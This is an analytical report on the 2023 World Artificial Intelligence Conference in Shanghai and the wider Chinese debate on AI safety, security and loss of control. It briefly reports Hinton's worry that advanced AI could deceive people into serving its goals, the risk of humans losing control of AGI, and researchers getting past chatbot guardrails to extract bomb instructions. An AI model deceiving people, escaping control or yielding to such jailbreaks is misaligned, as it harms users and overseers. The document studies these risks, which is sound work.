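# The 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and its sessions on AI safety

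## The conference and the Chinese debate on AI risk in mid-2023

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is China's flagship event on artificial intelligence and has been held in Shanghai every year since 2018. The sixth edition ran from 6 to 8 July 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. WAIC has eight joint hosts, which the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named before the 2023 edition. One is the city itself. Four are central agencies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which does the economic planning; the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; and the ministries for industry and for science. The other three are scientific bodies: the national academies of sciences and of engineering, and the China Association for Science and Technology. People who discuss the dangers of AI at WAIC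 are therefore speaking at a government-hosted event, but they do not necessarily represent the government.

The organisers want the conference to be a "technology leader, application showcase, industry accelerator, and governance council", according to their English press release. Shanghai Maritime University's *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍* (2023), an introduction to the conference for universities, uses the Chinese phrase 治理议事厅 for the last role. The phrase is closer to a chamber where people deliberate about governance than to a council that makes decisions.

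Much of WAIC is a trade fair. For 2023 the city announced over 400 exhibitors on 50,000 square metres and more than 100 tour groups of buyers. The academic side includes talks by prize-winning scientists and an award for young researchers, which went to ten of 235 papers entered that year. The conference has also featured some celebrities, such as Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, who discussed AI on stage at the 2019 opening. The 2023 programme included governance, but the organisers did not add a high-level meeting on the subject to the conference's name until 2024.

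The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, hosts its own large AI conference in Beijing, which is more research-minded than WAIC. China Policy's short briefing *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) says the event is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala" for its line-up of famous researchers, and counts more than 200 scholars and practitioners at the 2023 edition, some of them online. A deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, so the state was present there too, and the difference from WAIC is one of emphasis. At the conference, BAAI released a family of open-source models, and the researchers behind several well-known Western models explained how they had built them.

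Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, considers these the country's top two AI conferences. Its *New report on the state of AI safety in China* dates some Chinese experts' worries about advanced AI to 2016 and says more academics joined in after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Neither conference included a dedicated discussion of the subject until 2023.

### Safety, security and control

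Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from such models, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them, meaning they can no longer correct or stop them. Loss of control is a concern above all with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, because people may find it hard to supervise a system more intelligent than they are.

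In mid-2023, researchers at Peking University were working on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training then favours the kind they preferred. From May 2023 the university's PAIR Lab released open-source tools for "safe RLHF", a modified version that puts constraints on this process. The lab found that its model Beaver beat a similar model, Alpaca, on measures of safety. *AI Safety in China #1*, an August 2023 newsletter from Concordia AI, welcomed the work but said it was unclear how promising the method was.

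The Chinese vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) still found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, which leaves control itself undefined. "Controllable" (可控) is a common term in Chinese AI policy. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of that policy, pointed out that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who calls for controllable AI may therefore not be referring to the risk of humans losing control of it.

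The word *anquan* (安全) causes even more confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) distinguishes AI safety, which is about human control over AI, from AI security, which covers matters such as hacking and the content that systems produce.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "security" or "safety". On the opening day of WAIC 2023, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023) listed 法治与安全 among the conference's ten themes, which the city translated as "rule of law and security". "Rule of law and safety" would be equally correct, but a reader who knew the Western debate about human extinction might then expect sessions on loss of control. A product launch at WAIC's forum on trustworthy AI better illustrates what *anquan* usually meant there. On 7 July, the financial technology company Ant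 Group and Tsinghua University presented an "AI *anquan*" testing platform. According to Huanqiu's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0”* (2023), it tests generative models for hundreds of risks related to data security, content security and ethics, including leaks of personal information, ideological content, crime and discrimination. These risks are real, but none of them involves losing control of an AI system.

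Translators can also make the opposite mistake and write "security" where the Chinese means "safety". In June the Beijing conference held a forum called AI安全与对齐. Its hosts meant "AI Safety and Alignment" and invited speakers to match, but the English text of a preview, Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), has "AI Security and Alignment", which sounds like a session on network defence. Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous, a practice set out in its *中国人工智能安全全景报告(State of AI Safety in China)*. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that the two fields can support each other. For example, China's registry of algorithms, a security measure from 2022, might one day help to regulate AGI. That seems plausible and is a reason to watch security work, but it doesn't justify counting it as work on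 loss of control.

### Robin Li and the extinction statement

Worry about advanced AI had become much more public in China in the weeks before WAIC. On 26 May Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology gathering in Beijing to which Xi Jinping had sent a letter of congratulation. Li's speech, "Large Models are Changing the World", was mostly about benefits, but Li also said that people must prevent a loss of control over advanced AI and called on the countries with the most advanced technology to cooperate on rules. To Concordia AI's knowledge, no head of a major Chinese technology company had publicly mentioned loss of control before.

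This is easy to overstate, because Li also argued in the same speech that a country has to get to the "cards table" before it can have a say in the rules, which is an argument for building large models quickly. Baidu was building one of the best in China. Concordia AI cautiously read Li's remarks as a possible sign that Baidu would talk to foreign developers about safety.

Four days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement included no policy and no explanation of how AI would cause extinction, which made it easy for people with different views to sign.

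More than 370 experts and executives had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* when TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) appeared the day after its release. The three researchers were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement's current list of main signatories also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. They were a small share of the signatories, but they were well placed. Ya-Qin Zhang had been president of Baidu, and Zeng sat on the expert committee that advises the science ministry on AI governance.

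Zeng also took the argument to a wider public in the state-run newspaper Global Times, which published his article calling for global AI regulation on 4 June. The article appeared elsewhere as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023). Zeng asked countries to protect safety jointly while sharing the benefits of AI, and presented this as a condition of "healthy development", a familiar phrase in Chinese policy. Evidently, a state newspaper could publish a warning about catastrophe when it was framed this way.

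Others, such as BAAI's chair, Zhang Hongjiang, were more guarded. Zhang told the technology journalist Will Knight (2023) that AI researchers in China were deeply concerned about the new capabilities. Several Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed the open letter that spring calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. But Zhang said BAAI had long focused on more immediate risks. It would now do more on alignment, he said, but the issue was tricky because "smarter models can actually make things safer".

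### The Beijing forum of 10 June

BAAI's conference opened on 9 June, and its second day included the forum on AI safety and alignment, which Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated. According to Sixth Tone, the conference was the first of China's leading AI gatherings to devote a full day of speeches to the risks of AGI. The speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, as well as Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI.

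Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the forum by video link. He predicted that AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within ten years; Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) reports that he pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of global cooperation on nuclear power. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Altman proposed that countries agree on common norms and standards through an inclusive process, and that they find verifiable ways to build trust that others are developing powerful systems safely. He conceded that this would be hard and suggested that scientists start by sharing what they learn about safety. He also described scalable oversight, a line of technical work in which AI systems help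 people supervise other AI systems.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, then spoke with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) of Tsinghua, who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. They discussed how an AI's decisions could reflect everyone's interests, and how countries might reach agreement before an arms race over AGI began. Russell's main concern for the present was the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). He also said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not really answer questions, because they do not understand the world.

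Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, spoke about how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. Huang concluded that researchers know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk. He now expected superintelligence much sooner than before. He was most afraid of deception, because a system that is very good at deceiving people can get them to do whatever serves its goals, without acting in the physical world itself. He knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled much more intelligent ones. He had modest hope that, because people build these systems, they may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave humans and their relatives.

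Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed. He said in another talk that AI was "nowhere near reaching human-level intelligence", since models trained on text lack experience of the physical world and cannot properly reason or plan. He expected future systems to be controllable because their designers would set their goals through "appropriately designed cost functions", formulas that specify what a system should achieve. If designers can define the right goal and the system reliably pursues it, LeCun is right and there is little to fear. Achieving this is the problem of alignment, and LeCun, at least as Synced reports his remarks, assumed it would be solved.

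Altman's speech, Hinton's talk and the Russell–Yao dialogue took place at this Beijing conference, not at WAIC. The two are easy to confuse because they were only four weeks apart and Yao and another Turing Award winner, Joseph Sifakis, were on the guest lists of both. Wenhui Daily also reported on WAIC's opening day that a team from OpenAI would attend.

On 8 June, Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, appeared at Tsinghua University in Beijing with David Krueger of the University of Cambridge and Ya-Qin Zhang. All three had signed the CAIS statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) records their shared worry that profit-seeking companies were developing AI much faster than anyone was learning to make it safe. Krueger wanted to slow the arms race, and Tegmark hoped that AI itself could help produce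 mathematical proofs of its safety. The next day, at the BAAI conference, Tegmark argued for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. He said that researchers have an advantage over brain scientists because they can inspect every artificial neuron.

### The rules on generative AI

Chinese regulators were meanwhile working on different problems. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for services like ChatGPT, and on 13 July, five days after WAIC closed, it issued the final version as interim measures. It finalized these rules in three months, faster than its earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content), which took nine months, and on recommendation algorithms, which took four.

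The final text was milder than the draft. By Concordia AI's reading, the regulators dropped the requirement that training data and generated content be "truthful and accurate", and the requirement to retrain a model within three months of a report that it had produced banned content. They appear to have exempted research that is not open to the public, and they added language supporting AI development. The planning commission and the science ministry joined in the measures, though they had not joined in the two earlier sets of rules. Concordia AI took this as a sign of greater interest in growth. Both agencies and the Cyberspace Administration also host WAIC.

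The measures do not cover extreme risks such as losing control of an advanced system. They mention international cooperation and risk prevention only in general terms. Concordia AI thought the existing algorithm registry and security assessments could later help address such risks. Some local measures went further. Sixth Tone reports that cities and provinces including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong adopted measures in 2023 to promote AGI and large models, and that some of these also called for research into aligning AGI with human intentions.

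## The official programme and what its governance forums produced

The city described the 2023 programme as "1+1+2+10+N": an opening ceremony, a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions, ten themed forums and an open number of "ecosystem" forums for particular industries and companies. One plenary was about technological innovation and the other about industrial development. The Shanghai Municipal Government chose the ten themes: foundation models, smart chips, scientific intelligence (AI for research), robotics, brain-like intelligence, the metaverse, autonomous driving, data, rule of law and security, and blockchain. Only "rule of law and security" might refer to safety by name, since *anquan*, the Chinese word translated here as "security", can also mean "safety".

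The ecosystem forums were more numerous. Shanghai Maritime University's provisional timetable for the branch site at Zhangjiang, a technology district in Pudong, lists 16 forums, on topics including chips, supply chains, oceans, manufacturing and farming. None was about safety, ethics or law. By itself, this is weak evidence about the ecosystem forums as a whole, because the organisers had planned the Zhangjiang site around the metaverse and software developers. The timetable also omits at least one Zhangjiang forum, on blockchain and finance on 7 July, which appears in Tsinghua University's *【活动报名】“未来互联网 赋能新金融” 2022 世界人工智能大会区块链+WEB3 新发展论坛精彩抢先看* (2023).

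The final figures were close to what the city had promised. 杨 and 白 (2023), in *2023世界人工智能大会闭幕 32个重大产业签约总额达288亿元*, reported for state television that the conference featured over 1,400 guests, over 400 exhibitors and more than 30 large models. They counted five Turing Award winners, one more than the city had announced. The fifth was presumably Yann LeCun, who was not on the June list but took part in the opening. Companies signed 32 industrial projects worth 28.8 billion yuan, about $4 billion.

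Shanghai had good reason to care about the deals, because its AI industry had nearly tripled in four years, from 134 billion yuan in 2018 to 382 billion in 2022 (张 and 徐, 2023, *熬夜分析市场的事，就交给大模型吧*). The article was part of the Wenhui Daily's first-day coverage, most of which was about putting large models to work in industry. A shorter part on governance came at the end, under a heading to the effect that responsible governance is necessary but too much worry may not be. Still, the reporter heard much more talk of regulation than in earlier years.

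The prizes had a similar emphasis. The conference's highest award went to an aircraft manufacturer, a drug-discovery company, a research team at Cambridge, Huawei's cloud business and the chipmaker Qualcomm, according to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023).

史 (2024) wrote in the Wenhui Daily article *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* that WAIC had a section on governance every year. The presence of governance in the 2023 programme was therefore not simply a reaction to GPT-4.

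### Agile governance

In June 2023 the city said the conference would "continue to prioritize agile governance", with an "inclusive, prudent, and innovation-friendly approach". It announced three forums under this heading, on AI governance, on science and technology ethics, and on achievements in trustworthy AI. Their results were meant to contribute to a "secure, stable, and standardized development environment" for innovation and industry. The city thus presented governance as a way to help companies build and sell AI.

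The press release did not define "agile". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained the term more fully that November in *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), a report on governing large models. CAICT is a research institute under the industry ministry and was behind several of the releases at WAIC. The report described three difficulties for regulators: AI that evolves by itself is hard to control, models change too fast for rules to keep up, and responsibility for the output of a black box is hard to assign. It concluded that regulators could not settle everything before a product comes out. Agile governance instead combines binding law with softer instruments and divides the work among many parties. In December, CAICT's *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (2023) also described agile mechanisms as a way to balance development with *anquan*.

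This is a sensible approach to most of the harms that Chinese regulators were dealing with. If a chatbot invents sources, regulators can tighten the rules and the developer can fix the model. The approach works less well for loss of control, which nobody can correct afterwards. An agile regulator would have to act on early warning signs, so someone would need to look for them. It therefore matters which risks the conference's documents and tests covered.

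### The forums and their documents

Tongji University's Intelligent Society Forum was the main governance event with published results. It took place on the Yangpu district waterfront, away from the main venue. The organisers included a national experimental base for "intelligent social governance" and a Tongji centre on the same subject. According to Tongji University's *2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Successfully held* (2023), the organisers wanted to address the ethical, legal and governance risks of AI and to explore in advance what laws, standards and institutions an "intelligent society" would need.

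Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023) reports that Tongji released a risk assessment there, along with ethical guidelines for foundation models like the one behind ChatGPT. Both are probably on state television's closing list, which includes operational guidelines on ethical norms for large models (人工智能大模型伦理规范操作指引) and version 1.0 of a risk assessment framework for AI-generated content (AIGC风险评估框架). The titles fit, but the broadcaster did not name the issuers.

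Tongji and Baidu also published a white paper on who is legally responsible when a fully autonomous car causes harm. District officials used the forum to open a service centre that helps companies with AI compliance.

The risks speakers raised were mostly social. Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general of UNESCO, spoke by video about inequality, discrimination that AI systems learn from biased data, and the carbon emissions of language models. Shine's report of the forum does not cover loss of control, alignment, or dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a weapon. However, it is a short news story, and a general framework for assessing risk could include all three. The titles suggest a narrower scope, particularly "AI-generated content", which is a category of output rather than system behaviour.

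State television's list also included a draft "self-discipline" convention on the ethics of generative AI (生成式人工智能伦理自律公约), which was open for comments. This may be the "generative artificial intelligence initiative" that the city had promised in June. It could plausibly have come from the science and technology ethics forum, but the broadcaster did not connect the two or name the drafters. Such conventions are voluntary pledges, and this one was still a draft, so it did not yet commit any company to anything.

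The trustworthy AI forum on 7 July left a clearer record. CAICT, Tsinghua University and Ant Group released a white paper there on the technology and applications of trustworthy AI, the usual label in Chinese industry for reliability, privacy, fairness and explainability. AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*, an overview from Ant's technology arm, gives the contents of its five chapters:

- The opening chapter is about AI's new stage of development, the problems of trust that come with it, and global governance.
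- Chapter 2 covers industry practice: robustness against attacks, explainability, fairness, the security of data and models, and privacy.
- Chapter 3 applies these ideas to large models and generated content, including "generative attacks", security risks and fairness.
- Chapter 4 is about assessment, with detection tools, frameworks and case studies.
- The last chapter makes recommendations.

None of the chapter descriptions mentions alignment, loss of control or dangerous capabilities. The closest topic is attacks and security risks in chapter 3, which could include some kinds of serious misuse. Ant also had a commercial interest in the subject, since it was presenting new functions of its own testing platform at the conference.

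The other definitions of trustworthy AI at the conference were much the same. The computer scientist He Jifeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted secure and credible data, accountable system behaviour, interpretable algorithms, and a credible network and legal environment, according to CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023). Accountability and interpretability would also help with advanced AI, but in the remarks CGTN reported, He Jifeng did not present them as a way to keep control of it.

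CAICT also started a "Large Language Model Ecosystem Collaborative Community" with more than a dozen members, including Alibaba, Baidu, the online retailer JD and the computer-vision company Cloudwalk. Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023) lists its tasks as building an open service platform for language models, promoting exchange between industry and universities, and reducing "potential governance risks". The first two are about building and spreading the technology. Separately, CAICT joined Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wuhan University and Ant in a proposal to promote research on trustworthy AI and raise awareness of data governance, privacy and ethics.

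The institutions behind these documents did have an interest in alignment. CAICT's November report with the Chinese Academy of Sciences lists "value alignment" among the questions that everyone was discussing, and teams led by Shanghai AI Laboratory published two papers on alignment the same month. Companies had developed the standard vocabulary of trustworthy AI for earlier systems such as face recognition and credit scoring, and alignment had probably not yet entered it in July.

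Press coverage after the conference is consistent with this. *当AI沾染人类恶习之后……* (陈, 2023), an article in Xinmin Weekly, reported that experts at WAIC had called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. Its examples are all failures of reliability and content: a chatbot that insisted that Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were different people (Lu Xun was Zhou's pen name), another that supplied a journalist with eight experts who did not exist, and Microsoft's Tay, which users taught in less than a day to make racist remarks.

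### What a forum's title can establish

"Rule of law and security" is the hardest of the ten themes to interpret. The 2024 Rule of Law Forum was about the law and ethics of humanoid robots, with talks on topics such as open-source innovation and intellectual property in AI-generated products, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intl students bridge law, AI in Shanghai* (2024). If the 2023 forum was similar, it had little to do with catastrophic risk, but this is only a guess because organisers change their subject from year to year.

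The blockchain forum at Zhangjiang illustrates what can be learned from a programme. Tsinghua University's notice lists the time, the place, the three hosts (a financial data park, a financial industry association and a Tsinghua institute for private equity research) and the ranking of blockchain applications they planned to publish, and it advertises Joseph Sifakis as a guest. It shows who paid attention to the subject and whom they wanted on stage, but not whether Sifakis attended, what he said if he did, or whether he changed anyone's mind.

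The programme is good evidence that the organisers' priorities were industrial, but a topic's absence from it is poor evidence that the topic never came up. The ten themes give no sign, for example, that the Center for AI Safety had helped to arrange talks at the conference. Talk titles can also be ambiguous. According to Crossmodal Learning's *Prof. Dr. Jianwei Zhang at World AI Conference* (2023), the robotics researcher Jianwei Zhang gave a plenary talk on the opening day about the prospects of general AI and "Challenges of Safety and Ethics". The talk's title sounds close to the debate about AGI, but it would suit a talk on safe robots equally well.

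### The testing centre

At the opening ceremony, the city unveiled a centre for testing and validating large models, the 大模型测试验证与协同创新中心 (roughly "Large Model Testing, Validation and Collaborative Innovation Centre"). An alliance for pooling training data and a China Mobile investment fund were unveiled at the same time, and Huanqiu described all three as helping Shanghai to build a better AI industry. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), from the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, called the centre the "Large Model Assessment and Collaborative Innovation Center" and counted it among several new "industry alliances". Neither account named an operator for the centre or described any tests.

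The next day, work began on a national standard for testing large models. Wang (2023), in *Large scale model testing standard set for China*, reported that the Shanghai artificial intelligence innovation center would head the task team, with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile as joint leaders. Despite the headline, the team had only started drafting the standard. Most of its leaders developed models that the standard would cover, so they knew the technology well but also had an interest in tests that their own products would pass.

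The centre appears again in Shanghai's policy on large models for 2023 to 2025, which five city agencies dated 20 October and the city released on 7 November. The second of the eleven measures in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于印发《上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）》的通知* (2023) is to build a "national-level" centre with the same Chinese name.

This is very probably the same body. The policy says to "build" it, but it also says to form a data alliance for large models, which the city had already unveiled at WAIC. Most likely, Shanghai had opened the centre in July and now wanted to give it substance and national standing. The exact name matters because a separate Generative AI Quality Testing Center also existed by November.

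The centre was to look at performance, *anquan*, ethics and compatibility. The policy only encourages developers to use the centre, but it adds an incentive that could matter commercially, because Shanghai's state-owned enterprises and public institutions should give preference to models that have gone through testing and assessment. National rules already required separate security assessments and algorithm filings, and the city offered companies help with those. Most of the other measures concern growth, including a subsidy of up to 10 per cent on rented computing power.

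Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* compared the planned centre with the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and suggested that it might lead to a national institution. This was reasonable, since China often tries policies locally first. But the British and American institutes were set up to test frontier models for safety, whereas the Shanghai policy lists *anquan* alongside performance and compatibility and does not specify any dangerous capability. Guangdong's policy, a week later, went further and called for early warning of risks and catastrophes from AGI.

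Shanghai's AI industry association, which had supported the blockchain forum in July, held a forum on "Large Model Safety and Alignment" on 19 November. Participants discussed value alignment, hallucinations, robustness and how Chinese and English safety benchmarks differ. A district science official guided the event. As far as Concordia AI could tell, it was the association's first public event on the subject.

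## What speakers said about advanced AI, and who heard them

The documents released at the conference were mostly about reliability and content, but two speakers at the opening ceremony on 6 July talked about AI that might become more capable than people. Elon Musk asked for regulatory oversight, while Yann LeCun rejected strict regulation and said that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe. Musk appeared only in an eight-minute video, so the two did not debate each other.

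### Musk's case for oversight

Musk began by arguing that the computing power of machines is growing explosively while that of human brains is hardly growing, so people will do a shrinking share of all the thinking on Earth. Wenhui Daily, which printed an unusually full account of the speech, reports that he then turned to AGI, which he described as computer intelligence smarter than all humans. Musk said Tesla was not working on AGI but that it deserved attention, especially if there were eventually hundreds of thousands or even millions of such advanced computers. He said this "superintelligence" would be more capable than people and would bring risks, so there should be oversight.

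The inference from computing power to thinking is weak, because a data centre that streams films adds a lot of computation to the world without rivalling human judgement. But the worry about AGI doesn't depend on that inference. It requires only that machines may become more capable than people and may not do what people want. In the press accounts, Musk asserted the first claim and gave no argument for the second. Four weeks earlier in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton had at least named deception as a mechanism.

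It is also unclear what the oversight would involve. In the Chinese text, its purpose is to make the machines work in a coordinated and orderly way, which could mean anything from safety tests before release to traffic rules for robots. *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (He, 2023), a China Daily report, quotes Musk as saying in English that there is "some chance of a negative future" and that people should do everything possible to prevent it. These words are easier to defend, because a person can accept them without thinking the bad outcome likely. But "everything possible" is a demanding standard, and six days later Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. According to Deutsche Welle's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023), it was to build a "good AGI" as an alternative to those of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Musk also said that he had recently stressed the importance of regulating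 AI to senior Chinese officials, so he probably did not make the appeal in Shanghai just for the occasion.

Much of the video was about humanoid robots and self-driving cars, and reporters picked different parts of it. In *Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI*, Qu and Cao (2023) quoted Musk's "need to be careful" line, which referred to robots outnumbering people, not to AGI, and noted that he did not directly mention the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. TechNode (2023) reported his praise for China and his prediction that Tesla would reach full self-driving that year, but nothing about risk. Even Wenhui Daily chose Musk's confidence in China's AI for its headline. Many people who read about the speech would therefore not have learned that it contained a warning.

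### LeCun's case for open source

LeCun spoke in a dialogue with Yu Kai, the founder of Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars. On 8 July, Wenhui Daily printed an edited version of LeCun's remarks, which contains two distinct proposals for making AI safe.

On control, LeCun said that future systems would pursue objectives set by their designers, who could add further objectives as guardrails. These would require the system to be honest, not to deceive or dominate people, and to defer to human goals. He said designers should be careful with objectives that make a system curious, presumably because a curious system might try unwanted things. He called designing such objectives a hard engineering challenge. This is more cautious than his reported remarks in Beijing, where he seemed to assume that designers would get the objectives right. Engineers usually learn from failures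 and fix them, but people who worry about loss of control doubt that a system more intelligent than its designers would give them the chance.

In the other proposal, LeCun argued that AI platforms had to be open. He expected everyone to use the digital world through AI assistants, which would become the store of all human knowledge. He thought it would be bad for a few companies to control these assistants, and that training them would require contributions from many sources. He said he completely disagreed with people who wanted strict regulation because they feared what AI might do.

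These premises are plausible, but they don't show that open source is the only way to prevent a few companies from controlling the assistants. Competition law or publicly funded models might also do that. More importantly, the argument is about who should control AI, so it has little bearing on Musk's concern, which was AI that nobody controls.

One sentence in the edited text is probably wrong. In it, LeCun says that the best way to reach human-level AI is to build bigger autoregressive language models, which write by predicting one word after another, and that making them smarter also makes them more controllable. He had argued nearly the opposite in Beijing on 9 June. According to the Chinese technology site PingWest (2023), he said that current systems cannot reason or plan as people do because they take a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. The newspaper may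 have dropped a "not", or LeCun may have been describing a view he rejected. Either way, it would be unwise to quote the sentence as his opinion.

### What each side would object

LeCun's proposals for guardrail objectives and open release conflict, because a person who has downloaded a model can retrain it without the guardrails. Someone on Musk's side would also point to misuse, since malicious users can download an openly released model too, and its developer cannot take it back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which researchers at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a few weeks before the conference, lists malicious use among the four main sources of catastrophic risk.

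LeCun could fairly have replied that keeping a model closed did not make it safe. According to the Center for AI Safety's review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), the center's own researchers got past the guardrails of the closed models GPT-4, Claude and Bard, as well as Meta's openly released Llama 2, and got them to do things such as give instructions for building a bomb. But the company could still repair or withdraw a closed model, and this matters more as models become able to do more harm. LeCun's position was therefore fairly easy to defend for the chatbots of July 2023, but it is much harder to defend as a rule for AGI.

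LeCun could reply to Musk that a capable machine would have the goal of dominating people only if its designers gave it that goal, and that strict rules would favour the few companies able to comply. The first point depends on designers being able to specify and instil the right objectives, which is the same hard engineering challenge. The second is a real drawback of regulation, but its size depends on the rules, and Musk had not proposed specific ones. Both speakers had a stake in the debate, since Musk was about to launch an AI company and LeCun worked for one that released its models openly.

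The argument for open source probably suited the hosts as well. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips and, as Qu and Cao reported, was considering limits on cloud computing, but Chinese developers could still download American open models. The dispute was continuing in September 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published an article on whether it was safe for Chinese companies to release their best models openly.

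### Yao, Zhang Bo and the Chinese discussion

Andrew Yao, who had discussed an AGI arms race with Stuart Russell in Beijing in June, led a discussion at the same opening ceremony about theoretical breakthroughs and the future direction of the technology. In press accounts, he talked about robots. Yao said the next important goal after ChatGPT was a robot with several senses that could teach itself new skills in different environments. The obstacle was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, often took months to teach a new skill. Yao praised Gao Yang, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, for an algorithm that made reinforcement learning hundreds of times faster, reducing the time to hours.

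Yao thought this result had also tipped the balance in favour of reinforcement learning in a dispute among the field's leaders about whether it was the right path. He thought AGI was still a long way off. None of this is about safety, although a machine that learns by trial and error in the physical world is a good example of a system whose objectives have to be right. The difference from June may reflect the occasion more than Yao's views. In Beijing he was speaking at a forum on safety and alignment, and in Shanghai at a ceremony that also launched a humanoid robot. The newspapers may also have left out some of what he said.

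Of the Chinese speakers whose remarks the press reported at some length, Zhang Bo came closest to discussing the technical problem of alignment. Zhang is the honorary dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts him among the Chinese scientists most vocal on safety. At WAIC he said he had asked an early ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the real words, but it still made them up when he asked again on several later occasions.

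Zhang thought ChatGPT had shown "sparks" of AGI because it conversed like a person and could do many tasks across different fields. He did not consider it AGI yet, because it had reached this level only in language. He listed three faults: it inevitably made errors, small changes to a prompt could produce completely different answers, and it could not detect its own errors and was hard to correct. He also said that even the developers could not explain where its abilities came from. He thought understanding the models' inner workings would be the "golden key" to further progress, and he saw the governance of generative AI as an unstoppable trend.

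In Wenhui Daily's report, Zhang used factual errors to illustrate the problem with AI that people cannot understand or correct, and did not argue that it could lead to a loss of control. His remedy was a "third generation" of AI that is safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable, so that it can support new applications and industries. Still, the research he asked for is much the same as the mechanistic interpretability that Max Tegmark had recommended in Beijing as a way to keep AI safe, so people concerned about either reliability or loss of control could fund it.

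Another forum, held on 7 July, had a title that mentioned both opportunities and "risks" for the AGI industry in the era of large models. Wenhui Daily reported that the main problem was computing power. Dai Qionghai, of Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called it the biggest bottleneck in AI. He also worried about energy, citing a forecast that AI computing would use 5 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030. He proposed chips that compute with light, which he said would cut the energy for a game by the Go-playing program AlphaGo from a tonne of coal to a gram. Wang Yu, also of Tsinghua, estimated that if all 1.4 billion people in China used large models, the country would need at least a thousand times its current computing power. The "risk" in these remarks is that AI will be too expensive to run or that there will be too few chips. A speaker may have raised other risks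 that the reporter left out of an article about computing power.

David Patterson, another Turing Award winner, also spoke about energy. He explained how to estimate the carbon emissions from training a model and said that Google engineers had reduced them 57-fold in one case. At a forum on women in AI, Siddharth Chatterjee, the UN's resident coordinator in China, argued that more women should develop AI to prevent gender bias in algorithms. Speakers at several sessions therefore discussed harms from AI, but mostly harms that already existed.

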